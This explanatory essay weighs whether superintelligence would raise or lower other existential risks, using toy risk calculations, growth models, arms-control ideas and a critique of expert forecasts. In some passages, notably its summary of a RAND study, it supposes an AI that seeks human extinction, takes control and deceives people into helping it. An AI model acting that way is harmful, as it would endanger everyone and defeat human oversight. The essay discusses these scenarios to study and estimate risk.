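A state risk accumulates for as long as a condition lasts. A large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is an extra year in which it could hit. People face a transition risk once, when they pass from one condition to another. This risk does not generally grow with the length of the transition, so, as EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains, there is no general presumption for or against delay.

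Keeping nuclear weapons is a state risk, which accumulates for as long as we keep them. Switching on the first superintelligence is mainly a transition risk, which comes from the change itself. Superintelligence could amplify other dangers in both ways. The danger of a preventive attack during a sudden shift in power would be a transition risk. If AI allowed more people to design viruses, it would raise the state risk for as long as they had access to it.

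In an example with invented numbers, dangers other than superintelligence have a 0.2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe each year. Over a century this adds up to 1 − 0.998<sup>100</sup>, or 18.1%. Now suppose that superintelligence arrives in year 20, that its arrival carries a one-off risk *r*, and that it then cuts the yearly risk by nine-tenths, to 0.02%. The total risk over the century is

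$$1-0.998^{20}\,(1-r)\,0.9998^{80}$$

| When superintelligence arrives | Arrival risk (*r*) | Total risk over the century |
|---|---|---|
| Never | none | 18.1% |
| Year 20 | 10% | 14.9% |
| Year 20 | 13.4% | 18.1% |
| Year 40 | 10% | 17.9% |
| Year 40 | 6.7% | 14.9% |

Superintelligence arriving in year 20 lowers the total risk as long as its arrival risk is below 13.4%. When the arrival risk is 10%, it contributes 9.6 percentage points to the total, and the other dangers contribute only 5.3. If all of that arrival risk were AI takeover, superintelligence would have cut the other risks from 18.1% to 5.3%. With an arrival risk above 13.4%, it could still lower those risks while raising the total.

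Waiting until year 40 means living with the old yearly risk for another 20 years. The delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the arrival risk from 10% to below about 6.7%. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises a 2021 model by Binder with a similar general rule, that people should wait as long as safety is improving proportionally faster than the background risk accumulates. In the example, each year's delay has to lower the arrival risk by about 0.16 percentage points.

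This calculation can be applied to a July 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group would slow research, make AI companies more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. If that meant a ten-year delay, from year 20 to year 30 of the example, the delay would have to cut the arrival risk from 10% to about 8.4% to break even. That seems a modest improvement to expect from a decade of safety work. But if the yearly risk from other dangers were 1% instead of 0.2%, the same delay would have to cut the arrival risk to about 1.5%.

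In *Superintelligence 27*, Kenzi Amodei gives a reason to think that the risk of waiting is higher than Bostrom thought in 2014. Astronomers can detect about 10<sup>22</sup> stars but have seen no sign of a civilisation that has spread through space, so some step on the way to becoming one must be extremely hard. If humanity has not reached that step yet, it may be surviving a catastrophe. An AI takeover is a poor explanation for this absence, because an AI that spread through space would be as visible as its makers. Other dangers, especially early ones, would then deserve more weight. However, humanity may have already passed the hard step, which could be the origin of life, for example. An AI could also destroy its makers without colonising space.

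The acceptable risk also depends on whose lives people count. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only people alive now and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligent medicine could raise this to 1,400. Launching it would then raise their life expectancy if the chance of killing everyone was below 97%. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls the accelerationism he finds in the paper abhorrent. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations to later work, so his 97% is not a threshold for acceptable existential risk. Even for existing people, he often favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

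### Inspections, promises and crises

All these calculations assume that superintelligence would reduce the other dangers. It might do so by helping each rival check whether the other is keeping its agreements. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with the satellites each used to monitor the other's compliance with arms limits. A superintelligence could combine satellite images with records of shipments and power use, and might notice a missile factory that human analysts had missed. States could then accept deeper cuts in their arsenals, because cheating would be harder.

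But a system that could count every mobile launcher could also help destroy them. An inspection system would be safer if it confirmed the number of launchers without revealing where they were. AI itself is harder to inspect. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems easy to tell from civilian ones, for example with distinct hardware or watermarks that others could verify. Companies might join to keep access to valuable markets. A government that wanted a secret advantage could still hide military work in an ordinary data centre.

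Superintelligence might also make promises more believable. In the earlier example of preventive war, a permanent even split was worth 5 to the weaker state and a war was worth 4, but the stronger state could not guarantee the split. Suppose both states give a jointly built AI the power to enforce the split. If this fails, the weaker state gets its half for one year, worth 0.5, and then nothing. The weaker state does better by accepting the split than by fighting if it is more than 78% confident that the split will last.

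The weaker state would struggle to gain that confidence if the stronger state had built most of the system, because its experts would have to check for hidden loyalties in a machine more capable than they are. A machine that can bind a government to a promise can also bind it to a threat, which is why Schwartz and Horowitz worry about automated nuclear coercion.

Kreps argues in the same collection that AGI could improve judgment in a crisis. She starts from the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis described. When a state takes steps to protect itself, other states cannot tell whether the steps are defensive, so they arm in response. She points to the deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962, a period of repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She expects the years before AGI to be dangerous for the same reason, so getting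 through them faster would leave less time for miscalculation.

Kreps thinks that once AGI exists, it could give rivals a shared way of understanding crises. It might simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade, or trace the economic damage from sanctions, and warn leaders about consequences they had overlooked. Governments and companies could build their own systems and agree on how to test them and present the results. Even partly similar forecasts would help each side predict how the other would interpret a move.

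Kreps recognises that leaders might trust a flawed forecast, and that a state that revealed its progress could lose out to one that hid its own. She suggests tracking computing power, auditing hardware and monitoring energy use, and wants armed forces to develop procedures early for dealing with AI errors. Her argument depends on rivals being open enough to follow each other's progress. The collection's editors ask whether competition would make that openness less likely. If so, a faster race might shorten the period of uncertainty but make each year of it more dangerous. Kreps also puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, so what she calls "fast" could be slower than many AI researchers now expect.

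Better information also wouldn't solve the commitment problem behind preventive war. In the earlier example, where war costs 1, a government does better by attacking once it puts the chance of a shift in power above one in six, so an accurate forecast that raises its estimate from 10% to 90% gives it a reason to attack. A government that could predict exactly how far its rival would retreat might also push the rival to that limit, leaving no room for error. Kreps's proposal is strongest for wars that nobody wants, such as one that starts with a misread military exercise.

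### Abundance, vaccines and repaired software

If superintelligence made every country rich, people would have less reason to fight over food, energy or land. Countries could also afford protection that they now consider too expensive, such as clean air in every public building. But wealth would not resolve disputes such as who governs Taiwan. It would also let states buy more dangerous technology, and a commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion, says the fear of being conquered can drive them to spend on it however rich they are.

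A superintelligence might design vaccines against whole families of viruses before any of them caused an outbreak. This would lower the state risk from both natural and engineered pandemics. Designing, testing and storing vaccines in advance would avoid much of the delay from trials and manufacturing, but only for threats that someone had foreseen.

Software flaws might have a more lasting fix. Programmers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program does what its specification requires, which rules out whole classes of flaws. In 2009 researchers completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof took specialists years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code, while large programs have millions. A superintelligence could make these proofs practical for the software that runs power stations and hospitals. Those systems would then be safer even from attackers with equally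 good AI, because defenders would not have to find each flaw first. The proofs would not protect against a mistake in the specification, a faulty chip or an employee who gave away a password, and operators would still have to replace their old systems.

### What a model of growth implies

Economists have studied a broader version of the question, which is whether faster technological progress raises or lowers the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with a case in which the risk at any moment depends only on the level of technology, *A*. Let δ(*A*) be the rate at which catastrophes would occur at that level and *v* the speed at which technology advances. Cumulative risk, *X*, is then

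$$X=\int \frac{\delta(A)}{v}\,dA$$

The chance of surviving forever is *e*<sup>−*X*</sup>, where *X* is the risk accumulated over all time. Faster progress lowers *X* because society spends less time at each level. If a dangerous stage carries a 0.5% yearly risk, the total risk is 18.2% if society takes 40 years to pass through it and 9.5% if it takes 20. The yearly risk may rise at first, because faster progress brings the dangerous stage forward, even though the total falls. Staying forever at any level that carries some constant risk makes an eventual catastrophe certain.

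Wealth can strengthen this effect. As people get richer, an extra purchase matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Risk might therefore rise and then fall as an economy grows, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Expecting rapid growth also makes the future look more valuable, which gives a government more reason to protect it now.

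The result depends mainly on the assumption that danger comes from having a technology, not from developing it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider transition risks, such as an accident in a virology laboratory or the launch of an AI whose effects are immediate. They let this risk rise with the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. The cumulative risk then becomes

$$X=\int v^{\zeta-1}f(A)\,dA$$

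where *f*(*A*) describes how dangerous each discovery is. If ζ is 0, the risk is purely a state risk, and doubling the speed halves *X*. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed leaves *X* unchanged, because the same experiments simply happen sooner. If ζ is 2, it doubles *X*, because experiments are more dangerous when people do many of them at once. Safety policy can alter each of these results. But a superintelligence race in which rivals skip safety tests to keep up with each other looks more like the case where ζ is above 1.

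Policy also has to keep up with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, regardless of technological progress. If progress is slow enough, cumulative risk is finite and humanity has some chance of surviving forever. If progress is faster, the safety measures fall behind, cumulative risk becomes infinite, and catastrophe is certain. This is close to the argument that speed adds risk when protection needs calendar time. In the abstract of an earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) write that acceleration typically raises risk only if policy fails badly enough or acceleration contributes to risk directly. Both conditions seem possible in an intelligence explosion.

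In the abstract of their newest version, from December 2025, they conclude that the rate of progress that would minimise risk is typically positive and may easily be high. According to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), transition risk can limit this rate, but the rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. So the model is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but a weaker one for racing to superintelligence, because a positive rate could still be far slower than the one companies are now pursuing.

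The philosopher David Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model tied existential risk to consumption, when technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks. If risk doesn't depend on consumption, the model gives no strong reason to expect it to fall, according to *Summary*, a forum post on his work. The later model makes risk depend on technology directly, but societies still have to spend their wealth on safety, and rival states might spend it on weapons instead.

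*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a much less favourable result from different assumptions. In one of its scenarios, AI does nothing to reduce existential risks, and faster growth makes extinction more likely. The model's planner weighs the extra consumption against that danger, and almost never chooses AI if extra consumption quickly loses its value as people get richer. We can't infer from this whether AI is more likely to raise or lower these risks, because the scenario assumes that AI has none of the protective effects Bostrom hopes for.

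Superintelligence also differs from the acceleration that Trammell and Aschenbrenner considered in 2024, which sped up every sector of the economy equally. If AI sped up virus design tenfold but vaccine trials only twofold, the world would reach a stage with more powerful viruses and fewer tested vaccines than a slower path would have produced, rather than just passing through the same stages faster.

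### Protection for whom?

In the century example, everyone receives the same protection, but a real superintelligence might protect its owner first. Bostrom's 2003 list of what it could develop includes the elimination of disease, but also weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. The country with those weapons would face less danger of nuclear attack, but its rival would lose its deterrent, and the fear of that loss could start a war. Effective missile defence would create the same problem.

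Even a vaccine can endanger people who do not have it. The risk to its own citizens discourages a state from releasing a contagious pathogen, but secretly vaccinating them would remove that risk. Publishing the vaccine's design and helping other countries manufacture it would protect their people and make the weapon useless. Sharing a fix for common software has a similar effect, but a state that shared its missile defences would give up an advantage over its rivals.

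Governments may also accept risks on everyone else's behalf. Suppose a government sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction and expects superintelligence in year 20 to cut that chance by 90%. Over a century, launching superintelligence improves the government's own chance of survival even if the arrival risk is just over 50%. For humanity in the original example, the limit was 13.4%. Safety research could therefore backfire. If it reduced the arrival risk from 60% to 40%, the government would launch, although the risk would still be far above humanity's limit.

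Superintelligence could also increase other dangers before it provides defences against them. Suppose it arrives in year 20 with a 10% arrival risk, and the yearly risk from other dangers doubles to 0.4% for ten years before falling to 0.02%. The century's total risk is then 18.1%, the same as without superintelligence. If the yearly risk instead rose to 1% for those ten years, the total would be 22.9%. One bad decade could therefore cancel the benefit of the 70 safer years after it, at least when the calculation stops after a century.

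Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, a strategy he calls differential technological development. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that even several years of this could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near. Governments could fund work that uses existing AI to develop vaccines and software proofs, without waiting for superintelligence. Some protection also has to come early for political reasons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power will be feasible only if people work on them before an intelligence explosion. A country with a decisive lead would have much less reason to negotiate.

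## How large is the added risk, and how is it estimated?

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much superintelligence would add to other existential risks. The published figures measure related things, such as the risk from AI as a whole or the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic. To calculate the added risk, researchers would have to estimate each danger with and without superintelligence, then account for overlap between them.

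### An example with two risks

Suppose that without superintelligence, engineered pandemics have a 3% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century and nuclear war has a 1% chance. These numbers are invented. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

$$1-0.97\times0.99=3.97\%$$

Suppose superintelligence would raise the risks to 6% and 3%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then

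$$1-0.94\times0.97=8.82\%$$

As a risk factor, superintelligence therefore adds 4.85 percentage points. If it has only a 50% chance of arriving this century, it adds half as much, or about 2.4 points, and the total risk is 6.4%.

The risks may not be independent. A war between great powers, for example, could lead to both a nuclear exchange and the release of a pathogen. If nuclear catastrophes happened only in futures that also had a catastrophic pandemic, the total risk would be 3% without superintelligence and 6% with it. If the two never happened together, the totals would be 4% and 9%. The added risk could therefore be anywhere from 3 to 5 percentage points, compared with 4.85 if the risks are independent. If superintelligence also changes how much the risks overlap, the range widens to between 2 and 6 points. With risks this small, errors in the individual estimates will usually matter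 more than correlation.

If superintelligence also brings an independent 10% risk of AI takeover, the total risk becomes 17.9%. Raising the pandemic and nuclear risks now accounts for only 4.4 points of that, because in some futures a takeover would have caused a catastrophe anyway. Double counting is a larger problem, since a catastrophe in which a misaligned AI killed people with a pathogen could appear in both the takeover and pandemic estimates. Forecasters can avoid this by deciding in advance which category each kind of catastrophe belongs to.

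Comparing futures that have superintelligence with futures that don't can also be misleading, because an early catastrophe would prevent anyone from building it. Imagine 10,000 possible futures in which superintelligence has no effect on other risks. In 200 of them, a catastrophe happens before anyone can build it. Half of the remaining 9,800 get superintelligence, and 2% of each half later suffer a catastrophe. In total, catastrophe strikes 2% of the futures with superintelligence and 5.8% of those without it, because the second group includes the 200 early disasters. This makes superintelligence look protective even though it has no effect. A forecaster should therefore ask what would change if someone built superintelligence in an otherwise identical world.

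### What the published figures measure

Ord's 2020 book gives his personal estimates of existential risk over the next hundred years. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament on existential risks from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting other events (*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*). In July 2025 the institute published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. A newer project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), uses AI systems as the forecasters (Harford 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*).

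| Source | Event | Estimate | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from any cause within 100 years | 1 in 6 | Extinction, or permanent collapse or tyranny |
| Ord | The same, from unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | As above |
| Ord | The same, from engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | As above |
| Ord | The same, from nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | As above |
| Tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | Extinction |
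| Tournament | AI kills at least 10% of people by 2100 | 2.1% | Large disaster |
| 2025 survey | People cause an epidemic in 2028 that kills over 100,000 | 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matches a top team of virologists | Large disaster |
| AIRO | AI kills roughly a billion people by 2050 | Under 5% | Large disaster |
| AIRO | Catastrophe from any cause by 2050 | 8.5% | Large disaster |

Only Ord's figures cover existential risk in the full sense. They describe the future he expects, in which AI keeps advancing, so they can't be used as the risk without superintelligence. For example, suppose that superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving and would double the risk from engineered pandemics. Ord puts that risk at one in 30, or 3.3%, overall. Without superintelligence it would be 2.2%, and the possibility of superintelligence would account for the other 1.1 points of his estimate.

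Ord wrote that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. His estimate for engineered pandemics could therefore be anywhere from about one in 90 to one in 10, a range wider than the entire added risk in the two-risk example. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, MichaelA found even a factor of three surprisingly precise and thought that, after years of research, it might still be appropriate to be uncertain by orders of magnitude.

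Ord and the tournament's forecasters disagree about which dangers are largest. Ord rates engineered pandemics as about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war. Both groups in the tournament thought that biological risks were less likely than either nuclear war or AI to cause a catastrophe or extinction. Their answers on engineered pathogens got less discussion, because the organisers worried about spreading dangerous information and asked about them in a separate survey. The disagreement still matters, because if superintelligence doubled both risks, nearly all the added danger would come from pandemics on Ord's figures, but most of it would come from nuclear war on the tournament's.

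The tournament's AI figures in The Irish Times article *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) are the superforecasters' medians. The AI specialists' medians were much higher, at about 3% for extinction and 12% for the death of a tenth of humanity. Neither group's figures separate takeover from amplification. It is also unclear how to classify a nuclear war that started because one country feared another's AI. AIRO's estimate for catastrophe from any cause avoids that problem, but it doesn't show how much AI adds to the risk.

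### The survey of AI-assisted epidemics

The 2025 survey comes closest to measuring amplification, because the same people estimated the same danger with and without a new AI ability. The 1.5% figure is for an AI that can match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing experiments that have gone wrong. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most participants did not expect this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

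Later forecasts did not show a rise in the yearly risk to 1.5%, even though o3 had already passed the test. When the Forecasting Research Institute later surveyed another 77 people about Hong's laboratory trial, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. These were different people, and their question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. Still, the comparison suggests that what people say they would believe after an event is a poor predictor of what forecasters will believe once it happens.

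The median also doesn't show how widely the 77 disagreed. A quarter put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, at least a 200-fold difference. The institute also counts accidental releases as human-caused, so even the estimates made without AI cover more than terrorism.

An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is very far from extinction. If the annual chance of such an epidemic is 0.3%, the chance of at least one in a century is 26%. If the annual chance is 1.5%, it is 78%. To turn these figures into estimates of existential risk, a forecaster would also need to estimate how often an epidemic of this size would lead to a catastrophe from which humanity could never recover, which the survey did not measure.

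### Could these weapons kill everyone?

RAND's 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* covers this last step for three dangers. It examined whether an AI that wanted to kill everyone could succeed, and left aside whether any AI would want to. Its lead researcher, Michael Vermeer, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it.

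They found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads at the places with the most to burn, it would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to make all usable farmland radioactive.

The RAND researchers could not rule out extinction through pathogens. Vermeer thinks someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that would kill nearly everyone infected. The main obstacle would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports the study's warning that an attacker could combine methods, such as by using nuclear weapons against places where people had survived the disease.

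The clearest threat came from deliberate changes to the climate. Some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. RAND treated this as a possible refutation of its hypothesis, but could not say how AI would play a key part in it. The manufacturer would have to hide an enormous chemical industry from everyone else.

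In all three cases, the AI would need to have human extinction as a goal, control important physical systems, deceive people or persuade them to help, and keep working after its human maintainers had died. The last requirement may be unnecessary for amplification. If human attackers used AI only to design a pathogen, for instance, the pathogen could keep spreading after the AI's data centres had lost power.

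The study makes it harder to claim that any nuclear war or pandemic made worse by AI would end humanity. But it is weak evidence about the total existential risk, because it covered only extinction, not collapse or tyranny. Its nuclear finding also applies only to arsenals of about today's size. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three methods it studied. The organisation adds that an AI could take control without killing many people and then take its time to cause extinction. The second objection is about takeover, but the first also applies to amplification, since superintelligence might bring technologies that RAND didn't consider.

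### Modelling the pathway

A pathway model divides the route to a disaster into steps and estimates each one. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does this for epidemics caused by a terrorist acting alone. It starts from tests of what AI helps people do and converts the results into a yearly risk, using past cases, expert opinion and the frequency of similar events.

In the model, an AI lets an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also performs worryingly well in a study of planning attacks. The yearly chance of an epidemic then rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, which would mean about 10,000 deaths a year on average. Another version of the report gives a rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and about 12,000 extra deaths. Outside experts and forecasters who reviewed the work gave similar median estimates, but everyone was highly uncertain.

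Both versions imply that a typical epidemic would kill between one and two million people, so this too is a model of large disasters. Critics can see which of its steps they disagree with, an advantage over a bare forecast. Someone who thinks undergraduates would fail in a real laboratory can change the number for that step and recalculate.

Such models are harder to build for the political channel. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) maps six kinds of risk from a hazard, through an event, to the harm. For a biological weapon, the chain is fairly simple. Someone obtains a design tool, makes the weapon and releases it. For geopolitical risk, the hazard is already a tense relationship between countries, and Chin says almost any event could trigger a war. The harm comes from how countries react to the AI race, not directly from what the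 AI does. Chin deliberately gives no probabilities for the six risks.

Game-theory models of the race, such as Root's, assign numbers to what each country gains or loses from its choices. They can explain why two governments might sabotage each other, but they don't predict how often that would happen. RAND researchers gave a judgment in words in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. "Probably won't" would fit either a 1% or a 30% chance of war, a difference that matters greatly when estimating the added risk.

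### Do the numbers mean anything?

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. His statement renewed an old argument about such figures. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects that nobody has observed AI causing an extinction and that no field has a record of predicting one. Forecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency of similar past events, and here there is none.

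This objection is a little weaker for amplification, because nuclear crises and epidemics have happened before, but their history is consistent with a wide range of risks. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. If the yearly chance of such a war were 3.8%, there would still be a one in 20 chance of avoiding one for those 77 years. A yearly chance of 0.01% would also be consistent with the record. The record also doesn't show how superintelligence would change that chance.

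The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor support forecasting in general, but not as a basis for policy on AI existential risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that people trust numbers because numbers usually come from a tested method, but estimates of this risk do not. They add that governments owe citizens an explanation for costly policies, and "a forecaster thinks it is 10%" is not one. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky made the related point in September 2026 that such numbers express how confident someone is and are not measured odds.

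A good forecasting record can make a person's confidence more credible. People trust weather forecasters because it rains on about 70% of the days when they predict a 70% chance of rain. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested political experts in the same way, by having them make precise predictions with deadlines. Harford observes that waiting for the deadline is not a satisfactory test of a prediction that everyone will die. The best available substitute is to check how accurate the same people are on smaller questions.

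On that test, both experts and superforecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would learn to answer difficult questions and overestimated how much the answers would help novices in a laboratory. Most of those surveyed about epidemics expected AI to take at least five years longer than it did to match the virologists. Before the laboratory trial, the median forecaster predicted that 27% of novices with AI would finish the core tasks, but only 5% did. The virologists' median prediction was the least accurate, at 40%, and the superforecasters' was the closest, at 16%. Neither kind of question is much like predicting the end of civilisation.

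Estimates also depend on who is asked. People who already fear AI are more likely to study its dangers and to answer surveys about them, which could push expert estimates up. People who work for AI companies may have reasons to downplay the dangers or to exaggerate their products' power. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey in which a quarter of the researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses shaped by what people want, and in her book she takes the disagreement among them as a sign that forecasters are clueless. She still thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, and if she is right, the forecasts can't be entirely uninformative.

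An estimate built from a long chain of guesses can look more rigorous than it is, and its decimal places are no evidence of accuracy. If all of 11 steps must happen and each has a 91.5% chance, the result is about 38%. At 80% each, it is 9%. Few people could say whether 91.5% or 80% better describes their belief about a single step. *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, a forum post about the risk from AI as a whole, shows how much such estimates can change. Its author first combined 11 claims to get 37.5%, thought this was far too high, and cut it to 3.38% to allow for bias and for things the model had left out. A year later, the author's estimate was 17.42%.

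When an estimate multiplies the probabilities of a chain of steps, the errors multiply too. If all five probabilities in a chain were three times too high, or all were three times too low, the final estimate would be wrong by a factor of 243. Independent errors would partly cancel, leaving a typical error of about a factor of 12. The estimate can also be too low because it leaves out other routes to the same disaster.

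### Deciding without a good estimate

Governments and companies have to decide how much to spend on safety even if every estimate of the risk is poor. A government that declines to estimate the risk and does nothing is acting as if the risk were small. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined an advisory panel on AI safety partly because he did not know how worried he should be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he points out that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average.

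That is a good argument for studying the danger, but it requires some reason to think that the work would reduce the risk by 0.1%, rather than reduce it by a millionth of that or increase it. Even the direction of superintelligence's effect on other existential risks is uncertain, since it might lower them.

A rough estimate is most useful when the decision would be the same across most of the plausible range. For example, the experts in the 2025 survey thought that if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza, the yearly risk of a major epidemic would be 1.25%, and that stricter DNA screening and better safeguards on AI models would reduce it to 0.4%. Even if each epidemic killed only 100,000 people, that reduction would save 850 lives a year on average. Suppose the two measures cost $1 billion a year, or about $1.2 million for each life saved. In the bioterrorism model, preventing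 a death is worth about $12 million. In the situation the experts imagined, the measures would therefore be worth their cost even if their benefit were only a tenth as large.

The same figures barely help in deciding whether to build superintelligence. In the earlier example of total risk over a century, that choice depended on whether the arrival risk was above or below 13.4%, and published estimates of AI risk include figures both above and below that. Vermeer, who doubts that such forecasts help policymakers, recommends steps that make sense without them: fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the strongest greenhouse gases, and better monitoring for pandemics.

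### Measurements that could change an estimate

Repeating the laboratory trial with newer models would be one of the most informative measurements. After seeing the first results, forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to finish the core tasks in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 one. They had said in advance that their median estimate for a major outbreak would roughly double if AI made success five times as likely, and would rise from 0.3% to 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. After the real trial, the median fell slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of the 65 people who answered again did not change their estimate. The estimates were closer together afterwards, partly because people had also seen one another's forecasts.

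A better sign of the danger from experts would be whether teams without a rare specialist could use AI to do the specialist's work, and whether their designs succeeded in safe laboratory tests. Researchers could also track how many DNA suppliers screen their orders and how quickly health agencies find a new disease. If AI abilities rose while those defences did not improve, the risk estimate should go up.

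Nuclear risk is harder to measure because states keep the most important facts secret. Outsiders can still count warheads and satellites, and watch for countries that adopt launch on warning or let junior officers fire nuclear weapons. A convincing demonstration that someone could follow missile submarines for months would be a reason to raise the estimate sharply, as would evidence that a government had seriously prepared to attack a rival's data centres. A working system for inspecting those data centres would be a reason to lower the estimate.

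AIRO forecasts small losses as well as large ones, starting at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds. Forecasters can check the predictions of small losses within a few years, and frequent small disasters might be a sign that larger ones are more likely. The strength of that sign depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get bigger. For example, the survey gives a 0.3% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Killing everyone would take almost five further tenfold increases in deaths. The chance of extinction would be about 0.12% a century if each tenfold increase made an epidemic three times rarer, but about 0.0003%, or some 400 times lower, if each made it ten times rarer.

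Records of past epidemics and wars can help estimate how the frequency of ordinary disasters varies with their size, though they contain few very large disasters and no extinctions. Superintelligence might also change this relationship. A system that helped experts design more dangerous pathogens but refused to help beginners could make the largest epidemics more likely and small ones rarer. The drop in small epidemics would then wrongly suggest that large ones had become less likely too.
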